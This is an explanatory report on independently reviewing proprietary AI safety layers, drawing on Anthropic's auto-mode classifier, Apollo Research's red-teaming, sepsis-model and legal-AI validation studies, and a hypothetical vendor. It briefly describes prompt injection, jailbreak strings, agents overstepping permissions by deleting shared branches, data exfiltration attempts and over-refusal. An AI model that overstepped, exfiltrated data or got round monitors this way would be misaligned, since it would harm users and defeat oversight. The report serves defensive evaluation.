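# Independent review of proprietary AI safety architectures that lack published validation

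## What an AI safety architecture is and what an outside review does

An AI safety architecture is the set of components and procedures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. The usual components are input and output filters, a monitor, limits on what the system can access, human approval steps, a way to shut everything down, and rules for when a new version can be released. Some companies design their architecture from scratch, explain it in their own terms, test it only in-house, and then tell customers, based on those tests, that the system is safe to deploy. In an outside review, people who neither built the system nor are buying it examine that claim.

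This is most pressing for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying invoices. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer after reading it, but an agent's bad action may take effect before anyone knows about it.

### One action on its way through

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such architecture in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and manages software. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code, some on the programmer's machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

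An input filter runs before the agent proposes the deletion. A probe checks whatever the agent's tools return, here the list of branches, for planted instructions. Hiding such instructions in web pages or files to take over an agent is called prompt injection. If the probe finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning to the text and lets the text through.

Permission limits are the next check. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the project folder, where the programmer can review the edits later. Neither rule covers deleting things on a shared server, so the command goes on to further checks. A stricter set-up would have stopped the command here, because the agent would never have had permission to delete shared branches. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means that an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs.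 The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis by researchers, developers and government bodies, ranks it among the clearest points of agreement in the field.

An output filter then judges the agent's command, since the output that matters for an agent is its action rather than its reply, which is what a chatbot's filter would read. Anthropic uses a separate classifier model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent's explanations are removed so that it cannot argue for its command. A fast yes-or-no pass, which errs towards blocking, clears most commands, and only those it flags get a slower pass with written-out reasoning. The classifier blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the damage would be irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

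The system returns the refusal to the agent with the reason, and the agent may look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and hands the matter to a person. Other designs require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information recommends such checkpoints in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

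Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own code may well do better, but the artificial setting does less to explain why refusals fell over a session.

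Anthropic's system terminates the process if there is no person to ask, which is the simplest form of shutdown path. Singapore AISI lists more extensive safeguards, with switches for a single task, a session or the whole system, all out of the agent's reach, and ways to reverse what the agent has already done. A monitor works across many actions. It keeps tamper-evident logs and compares the agent's behaviour over time with what its operators have authorised, so it can detect harm that builds up in small steps, each of which seems too harmless for a filter to stop.

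Release rules determine whether and how quickly a version reaches users. For example, auto mode was optional at first. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans but left it optional for enterprise customers while their administrators reviewed the change.

All of these parts sometimes fail, so developers stack them to limit the damage from a single failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy, defence-in-depth, as a combination of safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it fails to stop. In March Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,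 the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Because the miss rate differed so much between the two sets of cases, it means little without a description of the cases used to measure it.

### Proprietary, novel, unvalidated

An architecture is proprietary when its maker owns it and decides who may see its code, scoring rules, thresholds and test cases. There can be good reasons for secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for deep outside scrutiny of AI companies but accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, since attackers could use some of them to break the safeguards.

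A proprietary architecture doesn't necessarily have a novel framework. A developer's framework is the concepts, measures and reasoning it uses to explain why its architecture works. It is novel when outsiders have no earlier experience with those concepts and measures. Auto mode is proprietary, but its framework is ordinary because it measures how often the system misses dangerous actions and blocks harmless ones. Any engineer can understand a miss rate of 17%. Outsiders can't interpret a score on a scale that one company invented until somebody shows what it measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for novel safeguards.

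From here on, this report uses the example of a hypothetical vendor that sells a safety layer for AI agents. The layer scores each action an agent proposes on the vendor's own "integrity index" and blocks the action if the score is low. The vendor claims that the layer stops 99.9% of harmful actions, and cites a test in which its own staff ran 2,000 harmful cases and the layer missed none. A prospective buyer expects its agents to propose a million actions a month, of which 1 in 10,000 would be harmful.

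That makes 100 harmful actions a month. If the vendor's figure holds for this buyer, the layer lets through roughly one every ten months. If it caught 99%, it would let through one a month. With a miss rate like the 17% that Anthropic found on its real cases, it would let through 17 a month.

The vendor's layer is unvalidated, and people easily misread the word. It means that nobody has published evidence, open to checking by others, that the layer achieves its purpose in real use. An unvalidated layer may be excellent. It may also have a good deal of testing behind it, and it helps to keep three situations apart:

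- Outsiders have tested the product and it failed. That is evidence against it.
- Only the maker has tested it. The hypothetical vendor is here: there is evidence, 2,000 cases of it, but all from one interested party and on cases that nobody else has examined.
- Nobody has tested it. There is a design and an argument for the design, and nothing else.

Treating the vendor's layer as if outsiders had found it inadequate would be unfair to the vendor, but it would also be a mistake to treat "no known failures" as a finding of safety. The Frontier Model Forum lists this mistake, treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, among the common flaws that reviewers find in safety reasoning.

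### Who checks, and what they check

Verification checks that a system is built and behaves as its specification requires. Validation checks whether meeting that specification achieves the intended purpose in real use. To verify the vendor's layer, an engineer would confirm that every action gets a score before it runs, that a low score always leads to a block, and that the agent cannot switch the layer off. The layer could pass all three checks and still be useless if low scores do not correspond to harmful actions, so validation would test whether they do for this buyer's agents.

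In its *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the user's requirements. Developers rarely know how their customers will use a system, and customers lack the developers' technical insight. The vendor could therefore verify its layer on its own but would need the buyer to finish validating it.

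The terms "verification" and "validation" are not used consistently. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies verification to claims about what has already happened and validation to the plausibility of claims about a future use. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim. NIST was still collecting comments on the definitions for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) until October 2026. Anyone who reads that a product "has passed verification" therefore needs to find out which meaning is intended.

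The ISO/IEC vocabulary also classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the product's provider, designer, owner or investors. A second-party check is done by those with a user's interest in the product, such as buyers, consumer groups and some regulators. A third-party check is done by people who are independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. If the hypothetical vendor hires a consultant but controls the work, the check is still first-party.

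Cooperating with the developer does not by itself make a tester a first party. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to attack auto mode with synthetic cases. It shared some of the successful attacks and kept a separate set that Anthropic never had access to. After Anthropic's repairs, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Much of that figure's credibility comes from the withheld set, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to it, but the published account of the work is Anthropic's own.

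The terms for checking a system also have distinct meanings. Evaluation is the broadest. In NIST's usage, it covers any documented determination of how far a system meets a set of criteria, including testing, which follows a fixed and repeatable procedure. The vendor's 2,000 cases are an evaluation. An audit is a third-party review that checks claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Companies also speak of internal audits, but these are first-party checks. Certification adds a formal attestation that a product meets specified requirements, and ISO/IEC (2012) treats it as a third-party activity. A certificate can be no better than the requirements behind it, and nobody has written requirements for an integrity index.

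A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Typically the developer writes it and the reviewer looks for weaknesses in the reasoning. The hypothetical vendor has offered a number and a test, but no argument connecting them to the buyer's million actions a month.

### What the outsiders add, and in what order

Brundage and colleagues say that developers' own evaluations tend to fall short because developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build and are under pressure to ship. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers missed in AI models before release, and the developers then addressed them. The Frontier Model Forum divides outside review into confirming what the developer did (by rerunning its tests or going through its reasoning), studying the same question by other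 methods, and lending expertise that the developer lacks. Lending expertise is useful, but it helps the developer do the work more than it checks that work.

A review begins with the deployment claim, a statement that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. "Stops 99.9% of harmful actions" specifies neither a use nor conditions. Once the claim and the criteria are written down, someone has to choose a reviewer who is independent and competent enough to judge them. The reviewer then needs access to the system. With black-box access, the reviewer sees only inputs and outputs, by submitting actions to the vendor's layer and checking which ones it blocks. With grey-box access, the reviewer also sees some of the internals, perhaps the integrity score behind each decision. With white-box access, the reviewer sees all of the internals, including the weights, which are the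 learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The next step is to test the system against a baseline, which is the same system without the safety layer or with an ordinary one, to show what the new layer adds. A test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs shows why a baseline is needed. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode, the safety layer, turned on. With auto mode off, the success rate was 0.09%. The models already resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the test could barely measure what auto mode added.

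A reviewer will also want adversarial testing, in which people search for ways to make the safeguards fail, as Apollo did. The measures need construct validity, meaning they measure what their makers say they measure. An integrity index, for example, might track how unusual an action looks rather than how harmful it is, and it would then miss harmful actions that look routine.

After the tests, the methods and results are published so that other specialists can criticise the methods and try to repeat the results. The reviewer then writes an opinion, which should convey the level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the review entitles others to place in the claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Finally, somebody other than the reviewer, usually the buyer and sometimes a regulator, makes the decision and has to weigh the opinion against the harm a single missed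 action would cause.

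## Why a framework without published validation is hard to judge

The hypothetical vendor's layer caught all 2,000 harmful cases in the vendor's own test. How much that should reassure a buyer depends mostly on how easily a worse layer could have passed the same test, which the vendor has not reported.

### What one pass is worth

Suppose the buyer gives the vendor's claim a 30% chance of being true before seeing any test. Suppose also that a layer that meets the claim passes its maker's test 95% of the time, and one that falls short passes 60% of the time. (These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has counted how often such claims hold.) Out of 1,000 such vendors, 300 have layers as good as they claim, and 285 of those pass. Of the other 700, 420 pass. So 705 vendors can advertise a pass, but only 285 of them, about 40%, have the product they describe.

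If 300 of 1,000 safety layers work as claimed, an independent tester who passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest will pass 270 layers that work and 70 that don't. A buyer who sees a pass can then put the chance that the claim is true at 270 in 340, or about 79%.

The rule behind both results is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the claim is true ÷ chance of a pass if it is false)

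Before the test, the odds that a layer is good are 3 to 7. A pass in the maker's test multiplies them by 95/60, or about 1.6, and a pass in the independent test multiplies them by 90/10, or 9. Good layers pass the independent test slightly less often, so its whole advantage is that more bad layers fail it. If only 10% of bad layers passed the maker's test, a pass would raise the buyer's estimate of the probability that the layer is good to about 80%.

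The main reason to expect a figure like 60% is that vendors choose which tests to run and which results to publish. A vendor's staff write test cases for the dangers they have thought of, which are the same ones they built the layer to stop. When the layer fails a case, they fix it and run the test again. Suppose a strict test passes a bad layer 10% of the time, and the vendor tries nine versions of the test and publishes the best result. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. This can happen without anyone lying and with every run as strict as the independent tester's, because the buyer isn't told about the other eight results.

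Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how an evaluation was run, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to set their own metrics rather than confirm the company's. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury worried, among other things, that such results may not carry over to other settings.

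Even without repeated tries, a single mismatch between test and use can make an accuracy figure misleading. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged such a mismatch in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text. According to the FTC, the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. On AI-written text that wasn't academic, the model was right about 53% of the time.

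CyberScoop reported in *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* that Workado had neither built nor trained the model, which came from a public repository, and that the 53% figure came from the model developers' own test data. So a developer's own testing can produce unwelcome results, and the problem here was that the seller advertised a different number. The 53% covers only AI-written text, so it doesn't show how often the tool flagged human writing as AI-written. Workado settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court weighed the evidence. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

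### No shared yardstick

Even on a fixed set of cases, a developer can get very different scores by choosing what to count. The best-documented example is a proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often recognise late. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built the model to score each patient every 15 minutes and alert staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

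*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using. The test used University of Michigan hospital records from 2018 and 2019, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

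In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Each figure was correct under its own definition, but only the lower one was relevant to whether the model could warn a doctor who hadn't already noticed sepsis. In a follow-up, the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before treatment or tests, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing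 doctors' suspicions* (2024).

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning each hospital needs to do. That is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it does little to explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC summarises performance over all thresholds and doesn't change when a hospital chooses a different one.

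Outside evaluators also differ in how they measure performance. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 198,494 patient visits in one Massachusetts hospital system, using three established definitions of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used one definition for 31,951 hospital stays and compared scoring by patient with scoring by individual prediction.

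| Study | What the researchers varied | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition based on Medicare's quality reporting | 0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition most common in clinical research | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Definition for public health surveillance | 0.85 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One score per hospital stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Every prediction scored separately | 0.62 |
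| Tuttle and colleagues | Every prediction, with repeat alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 |

The muting in the last row is ordinary hospital practice. Staff silence alerts they take to be false, so an early false alarm can suppress a later warning that would have mattered for a patient who develops sepsis. The same model on the same patients therefore ranges from good to nearly useless, depending on whether the researcher counts patients or alerts and on what the staff do with the alerts.

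The vendor's integrity index requires the same choices, with less guidance on how to make them. Specialists have written a definition of sepsis, but no definition of "harmful action" binds this vendor. Suppose an agent tries to delete a shared folder four times, and the layer blocks only the first three attempts. The vendor could report a 75% success rate even though the buyer has lost the folder. A vendor that may choose the definition after seeing the results has one more way to make a bad layer pass.

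### No comparison with ordinary safeguards

Without a baseline, a good score doesn't show what a layer adds. Wong and colleagues supplied one for Epic's sepsis model in 2021 by looking at what doctors had done without it. The model identified 183 sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis. Epic cited the same 183 in its defence, as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The figure can reasonably be used to criticise the model or to defend it. Helping 183 people with a deadly condition is valuable, but the model also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of the 183. A hospital can weigh that benefit against the extra alerts, which it couldn't do with an AUC alone.

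If ordinary permission limits would already stop 90 of the hypothetical buyer's 100 harmful actions a month, the layer's value depends on how many of the other ten it stops. The vendor's 2,000 cases may be mostly actions that a simple rule would have blocked. If so, a 99.9% claim based on them would be weak evidence of how well the layer handles those ten.

Comparison can also help a vendor, as it did with legal research tools. Language models sometimes invent court cases or misstate real ones, an error called hallucination. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold tools that retrieve relevant legal documents and have a model write an answer from them. Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Neither company had published evidence when Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the tools on 202 legal questions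 in *Hallucination-Free?*.

The researchers registered their questions publicly before testing the products, so that they couldn't later select the ones that made the products look bad. Three people graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. A fourth person, who hadn't seen their marks, rescored a sample of 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on a third. The wrong answers were often hard to spot. In one, Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law.

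All three tools still hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used as a baseline. The vendors could have truthfully claimed that retrieval reduces errors, but they advertised a much stronger claim that was false. LexisNexis can argue that its promise was about citations, while the researchers judged whole answers. Magesh and colleagues found that the companies used the word "hallucination" inconsistently, which again makes it unclear what standard to judge their claims by.

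They also wrote deliberately hard questions, and they warn that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Still, a single hallucination is enough to refute a promise of none. The hypothetical vendor's claim to stop 99.9% of harmful actions is harder to refute, because a layer that meets it will still miss some. A critic who finds three misses can't refute the claim without knowing how many harmful actions of that kind the layer faced.

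### No record of failures and no history of attack

The vendor may add that no customer has reported a problem. How much that shows depends on whether a problem would have become known. If customers must report failures and anyone can read the reports, a year without any is evidence that the layer works, because a bad layer would probably have produced some. But when each customer deals privately with the vendor, good and bad layers look the same from outside, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence. Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, and hospitals across the United States received its false alarms, but the Michigan figures came out only in 2021.

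Software security has conventions for whom to tell about a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it. At an October 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that nothing similar existed for AI flaws. If the flaw is in a model that other companies build on, for example, it isn't clear whether to tell the developer, those companies or both. Another speaker, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed a coordinated process for disclosing AI flaws, modelled on the one for software.

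A safety layer is also hard to judge if nobody has attacked it. The vendor's staff wrote 2,000 cases and recorded the results, but the test didn't include an attacker who could try something else after being blocked. Magesh and colleagues describe a case in which researchers published strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards. OpenAI appears to have blocked those strings, but one of the researchers said that numerous others still worked. Blocking the published strings raises the score on a known test but leaves the weakness in place.

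The buyer's estimate of one miss every ten months is correct if harmful actions are accidents that arrive at random and the vendor's figure holds. But an attacker who finds one gap will send everything through it, and the miss rate will then have no relation to the average over 2,000 assorted cases. There is also reason to expect gaps in a product with no history of attack. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same workshop that ordinary secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

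### Unknown limits of use

The obstacles so far make it easier for a bad layer to pass. A layer can also pass a fair test and then fail at the buyer's site, because conditions there differ from those of the test. The second version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much sites can differ even when a product works. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the maker's claim held up.

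The settings, however, did not carry over between hospital systems. One system had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. Epic also advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. That limit excluded about 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at another, because some hospitals are slower to run the blood test. For warnings of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff faced between 21 and 35 alerts for each true case.

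The researchers also kept the first version running in the background, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 at the worst site to 0.84 at the best. The best result was about as good as Epic had originally claimed, and the worst was roughly what the Michigan team found in 2021. Neither hospital could have known in advance how well the model would perform there.

The hypothetical buyer knows less than those hospitals did. The 2,000 cases might come from agents that write software, while the buyer's agents pay invoices. An independent pass would justify 79% confidence in the claim, but only under the conditions of the test. The vendor may also change the product after the test. Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change during their study and couldn't tell whether LexisNexis or the supplier of the underlying model was responsible.

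### What the failures leave open

Epic's first model, Workado's detector and the legal tools are well known because they fell short, so they don't show how often makers' claims fail when outsiders test them. Some claims survive, as Epic's second version shows, and nobody has tested a random sample of proprietary AI claims. The buyer's starting estimate of 30% is therefore a judgement, and it affects how much confidence an independent pass can justify. A buyer who starts at 10% gets to only 50% after a pass, while one who starts at 70% gets to about 95%.

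The results also go out of date. The legal study appeared in a journal in 2025 with the same range, 17% to 33%, but it tested products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released new ones, LexisNexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel in August 2025. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). This case shows that the tool can still contribute to errors, but not how often it does.

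A newer outside test was limited by which vendors took part. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published results on 200 questions of US legal research, but they covered only three specialist products and ChatGPT, as Legal IT Insider reported in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in. A third company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark didn't suit enterprise tools, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. When vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results are selective even if outsiders designed and ran the test. A vendor could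 enter several such tests and publish only the one it passed.

Going without an outside test is different from refusing one. If nobody has offered to test the hypothetical vendor's layer, the buyer has no reason to go below the 40% confidence reached after the vendor's own test. A refusal can count against the vendor, but only if makers of bad layers refuse more often than makers of good ones. If 80% of the former and 50% of the latter would refuse, a refusal lowers the buyer's confidence to about 30%, which cancels the gain from the vendor's own test. Makers of good layers also have reasons to refuse, such as cost or a benchmark that doesn't fit their product.

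Legitimate confidentiality is another such reason, though a vendor can withhold details from the public and still share them with buyers. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the first model, and Dutta and colleagues confirm that customers can see full details of how Epic developed the second. But access helps only those who use it, and Wong and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that health systems commonly install sepsis models without checking them locally. Testers also have reason to keep their questions confidential, because a vendor that sees them can fix those particular answers without fixing the general fault.

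The vendor's best reply is that every new method starts out unvalidated. For example, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model in August 2025, when no outside team had yet published a test of it at more than one health system. Later results showed that it outperformed the old version on every measure at all four sites. A hospital that had waited for publication would have used a worse model in the meantime, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

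Hospitals could avoid choosing between trust and delay by running the model in silent mode, in which it scored real patients but clinicians didn't see the scores. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both studied it this way. The hypothetical buyer could do the same for a month, letting the layer score a million actions without blocking any while the existing safeguards stay in force. If someone then identified the 100 or so harmful actions, the buyer could detect a layer that misses 17% of them, but 100 is far too few to confirm a claimed catch rate of 99.9%.

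## Turning the developer's claims into testable ones

The vendor claims that the layer "stops 99.9% of harmful actions" but doesn't define "harmful". The buyer's month in silent mode would show nothing until somebody decided which of the million actions were harmful. The claim also doesn't specify what kind of agent the layer protects, where the danger comes from or what result would prove the vendor wrong. A reviewer therefore rewrites the claim with the vendor and the buyer before running any tests.

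### Rewriting the claim

The reviewer first defines the harms. The buyer's agents pay invoices, so the harms might be paying the wrong party or the wrong amount, changing a supplier's bank details without authorisation, and sending payment records outside the company. The definition also needs a counting rule, so that four attempts at the same bad payment, one of which succeeds, count as one miss.

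The reviewer next specifies the conditions of use, meaning which agents, how much work, and which version and settings of the layer. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include its conditions and to expire when they no longer hold. If the vendor retrains the layer in March, for example, a February test covers a version the buyer no longer has.

The reviewer also has to ask who or what causes the harm. An agent may pay the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice or because a fraudster hid instructions in one. A miss rate works for accidental errors, but a fraudster will repeat any attack that succeeds, so the vendor needs a different kind of claim about attackers. It could claim, for example, that a skilled team with two weeks of access won't find an attack that works twice. If the vendor doesn't want to cover dishonest employees, it can state that exclusion in the claim.

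For mistakes, the quantity to measure is the miss rate, and the vendor's threshold is 0.1%, or one miss every ten months for this buyer. But a layer that blocks everything never misses, so the claim also needs a limit on how many harmless actions the layer blocks. Desai, Truong and colleagues found this trade-off across 53 language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the buyer's staff would have to sort out about 4,000 wrongly blocked actions every month. If they can handle 1,000, the limit is 0.1% of harmless actions.

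The baseline is the buyer's existing payment caps and list of approved suppliers. Suppose these would stop 90 of the 100 harmful actions a month by themselves. If the layer misses 0.1% of all harmful actions, as the vendor claims, it lets one through every ten months. In the worst case, every miss comes from the ten a month that the baseline doesn't stop, so the vendor's figure implies that the layer stops at least 99% of those. A pass mark of 99% for these actions, rather than 99.9%, therefore still holds the vendor to its claim.

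Finally, everyone agrees on what would count as failure before seeing any results. A layer that misses exactly 0.1% would miss six or more of 2,000 fresh cases less than 2% of the time, so six misses could be the limit. (Fewer than six wouldn't prove the claim, because a somewhat worse layer could easily do as well in a sample of that size.)

The vendor's claim started out as:

> The layer stops 99.9% of harmful actions.

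After rewriting, it might read:

> This claim covers the tested version and settings, with the buyer's agents paying invoices and taking up to a million actions a month. The layer misses at most 0.1% of the wrong payments, unauthorised account changes and disclosures that the agents' own mistakes would cause. It stops at least 99% of those harmful actions that payment caps and the approved-supplier list would let through, and blocks at most 0.1% of harmless actions. A skilled team with two weeks of access finds no attack that works twice. The claim fails if the layer misses six or more of 2,000 new cases in the buyer's usual mix, blocks more than 1,000 harmless actions in a month, or lets the same attack through twice.

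A vendor with hundreds of customers can reasonably object that it can't negotiate a claim with each of them. It could instead write one claim for each common type of use. A customer whose use isn't covered would then know that the vendor has claimed nothing about it.

### Whether the vendor's index can be the yardstick

The rewritten claim doesn't mention the integrity index. The vendor may want it included, because the layer already computes a score for every action and an average is easy to report. A reviewer can judge the layer by that score only if the index is a suitable criterion.

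Auditors have a general test for this in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for reviews of anything other than past financial accounts. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify as criteria. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives an example from AI. An auditor can't check the claim that a system "is fair", but can check whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

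| Characteristic | Meaning in ISAE 3000 | Question about the integrity index |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help users make their decision | Does a score help the buyer estimate losses? |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably affect the decision | Does the index register harm that builds up over many small payments? |
| Reliability | Different reviewers get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Would two reviewers who scored the same actions agree? |
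| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Did the vendor fix the formula and the blocking threshold before seeing the test results? |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the results | Can the buyer tell what a ten-point drop means? |

A proprietary index can be acceptable as criteria for a review. The IAASB includes criteria developed for sale among the kinds a reviewer may encounter, but it presumes criteria are suitable only if they are set by law or by recognised experts following a transparent process. The reviewer therefore has to establish that the vendor's index is suitable. The buyer also has to be able to see the criteria. The vendor could meet this requirement without publishing its formula by showing it to the buyer and the reviewer, as long as the reviewer's report mentions the restriction.

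The integrity index would probably be reliable, because software usually gives the same action the same score until somebody updates it. It would be weaker on relevance, since nobody outside the company has shown that low scores correlate with losses. It would also be incomplete if it scored each action separately, because fifty small payments to a fraudster might each look fine.

A reviewer who finds the criteria unsuitable before taking the job must raise the problem with the client. If the client can't fix it, the reviewer must decline to do the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it. The reviewer may still examine a part that has suitable criteria, such as whether every action gets a score before it runs, but may need to state in the report that it doesn't cover the whole product. A reviewer who discovers the problem midway must consider withdrawing, and can't give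 a clean opinion if they stay. For this buyer, the easiest solution is to count bad payments, as the rewritten claim does, and treat the index as one more part of the product to test.

A lack of criteria has already caused problems for auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission based the method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but they largely lacked criteria for how the algorithms behaved, so each audit firm had to develop its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, had campaigned for the use of ISAE 3000, so Brown's criticism of the standard is more credible than the praise for it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, likewise find that many AI evaluation methods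 lack concrete standards. They propose a rubric, which they have tried on two systems and discussed with six experts.

### What a high score would have to mean

If the vendor insists that its index measures harm, the reviewer has to test its construct validity. Four payments are enough to show how:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | A large payment to an unknown account that belongs to a fraudster | A large first payment to a genuine new supplier |
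| Routine | The usual monthly sum to a regular supplier, whose bank details a fraudster has changed | The usual monthly sum to a regular supplier |

An index that tracks harm gives low scores to both harmful payments, while one that tracks unusualness gives them to both unusual payments. If all of the vendor's 2,000 cases were obvious frauds, either index would have caught every one, so a perfect result couldn't show which the vendor had built. The difference matters to the buyer because payment caps and supplier lists already stop most unusual payments. An index of unusualness could stop only the 90 harmful actions a month that those controls already stop, and miss the other ten.

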